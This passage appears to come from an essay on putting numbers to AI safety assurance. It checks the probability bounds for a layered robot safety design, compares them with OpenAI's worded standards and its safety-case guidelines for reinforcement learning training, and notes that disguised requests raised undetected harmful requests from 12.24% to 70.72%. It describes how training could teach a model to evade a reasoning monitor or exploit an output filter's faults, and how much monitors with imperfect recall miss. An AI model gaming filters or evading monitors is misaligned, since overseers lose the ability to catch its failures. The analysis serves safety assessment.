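This is a valid lower limit on the probability of safe operation if the three inputs are right. The paper also presents a second formula as a lower limit, but it is an upper limit because it adds back too much for cases in which all three layers fail together. It gives 0.830, while an exact formula with the same inputs gives 0.826. Another exact formula gives 0.857. The two exact formulas should agree, but they don't because their illustrative inputs cannot all be true of one system.

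Even the most favourable result means a failure in about one task in seven, which would not meet the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. Bensalem and colleagues call their estimates illustrative and offer the formulas as a target for certification, not as ready-to-use certificates. The benchmark behind the second layer also shows how much a borrowed failure rate can change. When people disguised the requests to mislead the models, the share that went undetected rose from 12.24% to 70.72%. If the robot's checker did that badly, the lower limit would fall from 0.77 to 0.16.

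The three layers also combine differently from a model and its filter. Each layer handles a separate danger, so the robot is safe only if all three succeed, and every added layer brings another way to fail. If the layers share a weakness, more of their failures coincide, so the robot fails less often overall than it would if the failures were independent. Bensalem and colleagues therefore rightly regard the independence assumption as pessimistic for their design. It would be optimistic for a model with a backup filter, because that system fails only when both fail together, which a shared weakness makes more likely.

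OpenAI states its own standard in words rather than numbers. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". In its November 2026 account of its safeguards, OpenAI likewise describes evaluating whether several layers of protection are sufficient in combination. It adds that the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed why OpenAI should not rely on isolation alone. Stating the standard in words avoids false precision, but people outside the company can't tell from "sufficient" whether the layers together should fail once in 1,000 demands or once in 100,000. They also need to know which layers could fail for the same reason, and whether any layer is simple enough to support a claim of perfection.

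In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each advance in capability brings new complexity.

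According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the run. These vetoes have the same weakness as redundant computers, because five managers who read the same document may all miss the same gap in it. A fifth signature therefore adds much less than an independent hazard analysis would.

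The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model afterwards. One guideline is relevant to the two-channel bound. OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade a monitor that reads it. An output filter needs similar protection. If training rewards a model whenever a forbidden command gets past the filter, it will reinforce outputs that exploit the filter's faults. The model's failures would then depend on those faults, and the bound of 1 in 100,000 would no longer hold, even without a human opponent.

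The guidelines also say that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a time limit. The timer for this is simple enough that engineers could check its every state, but it starts only after a monitor recognises a misaligned action and raises an alert. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants this monitor to have high recall, meaning it should catch a large share of such actions. A monitor with 99% recall would still miss about 1 in 100 of them, even if the timer worked perfectly.
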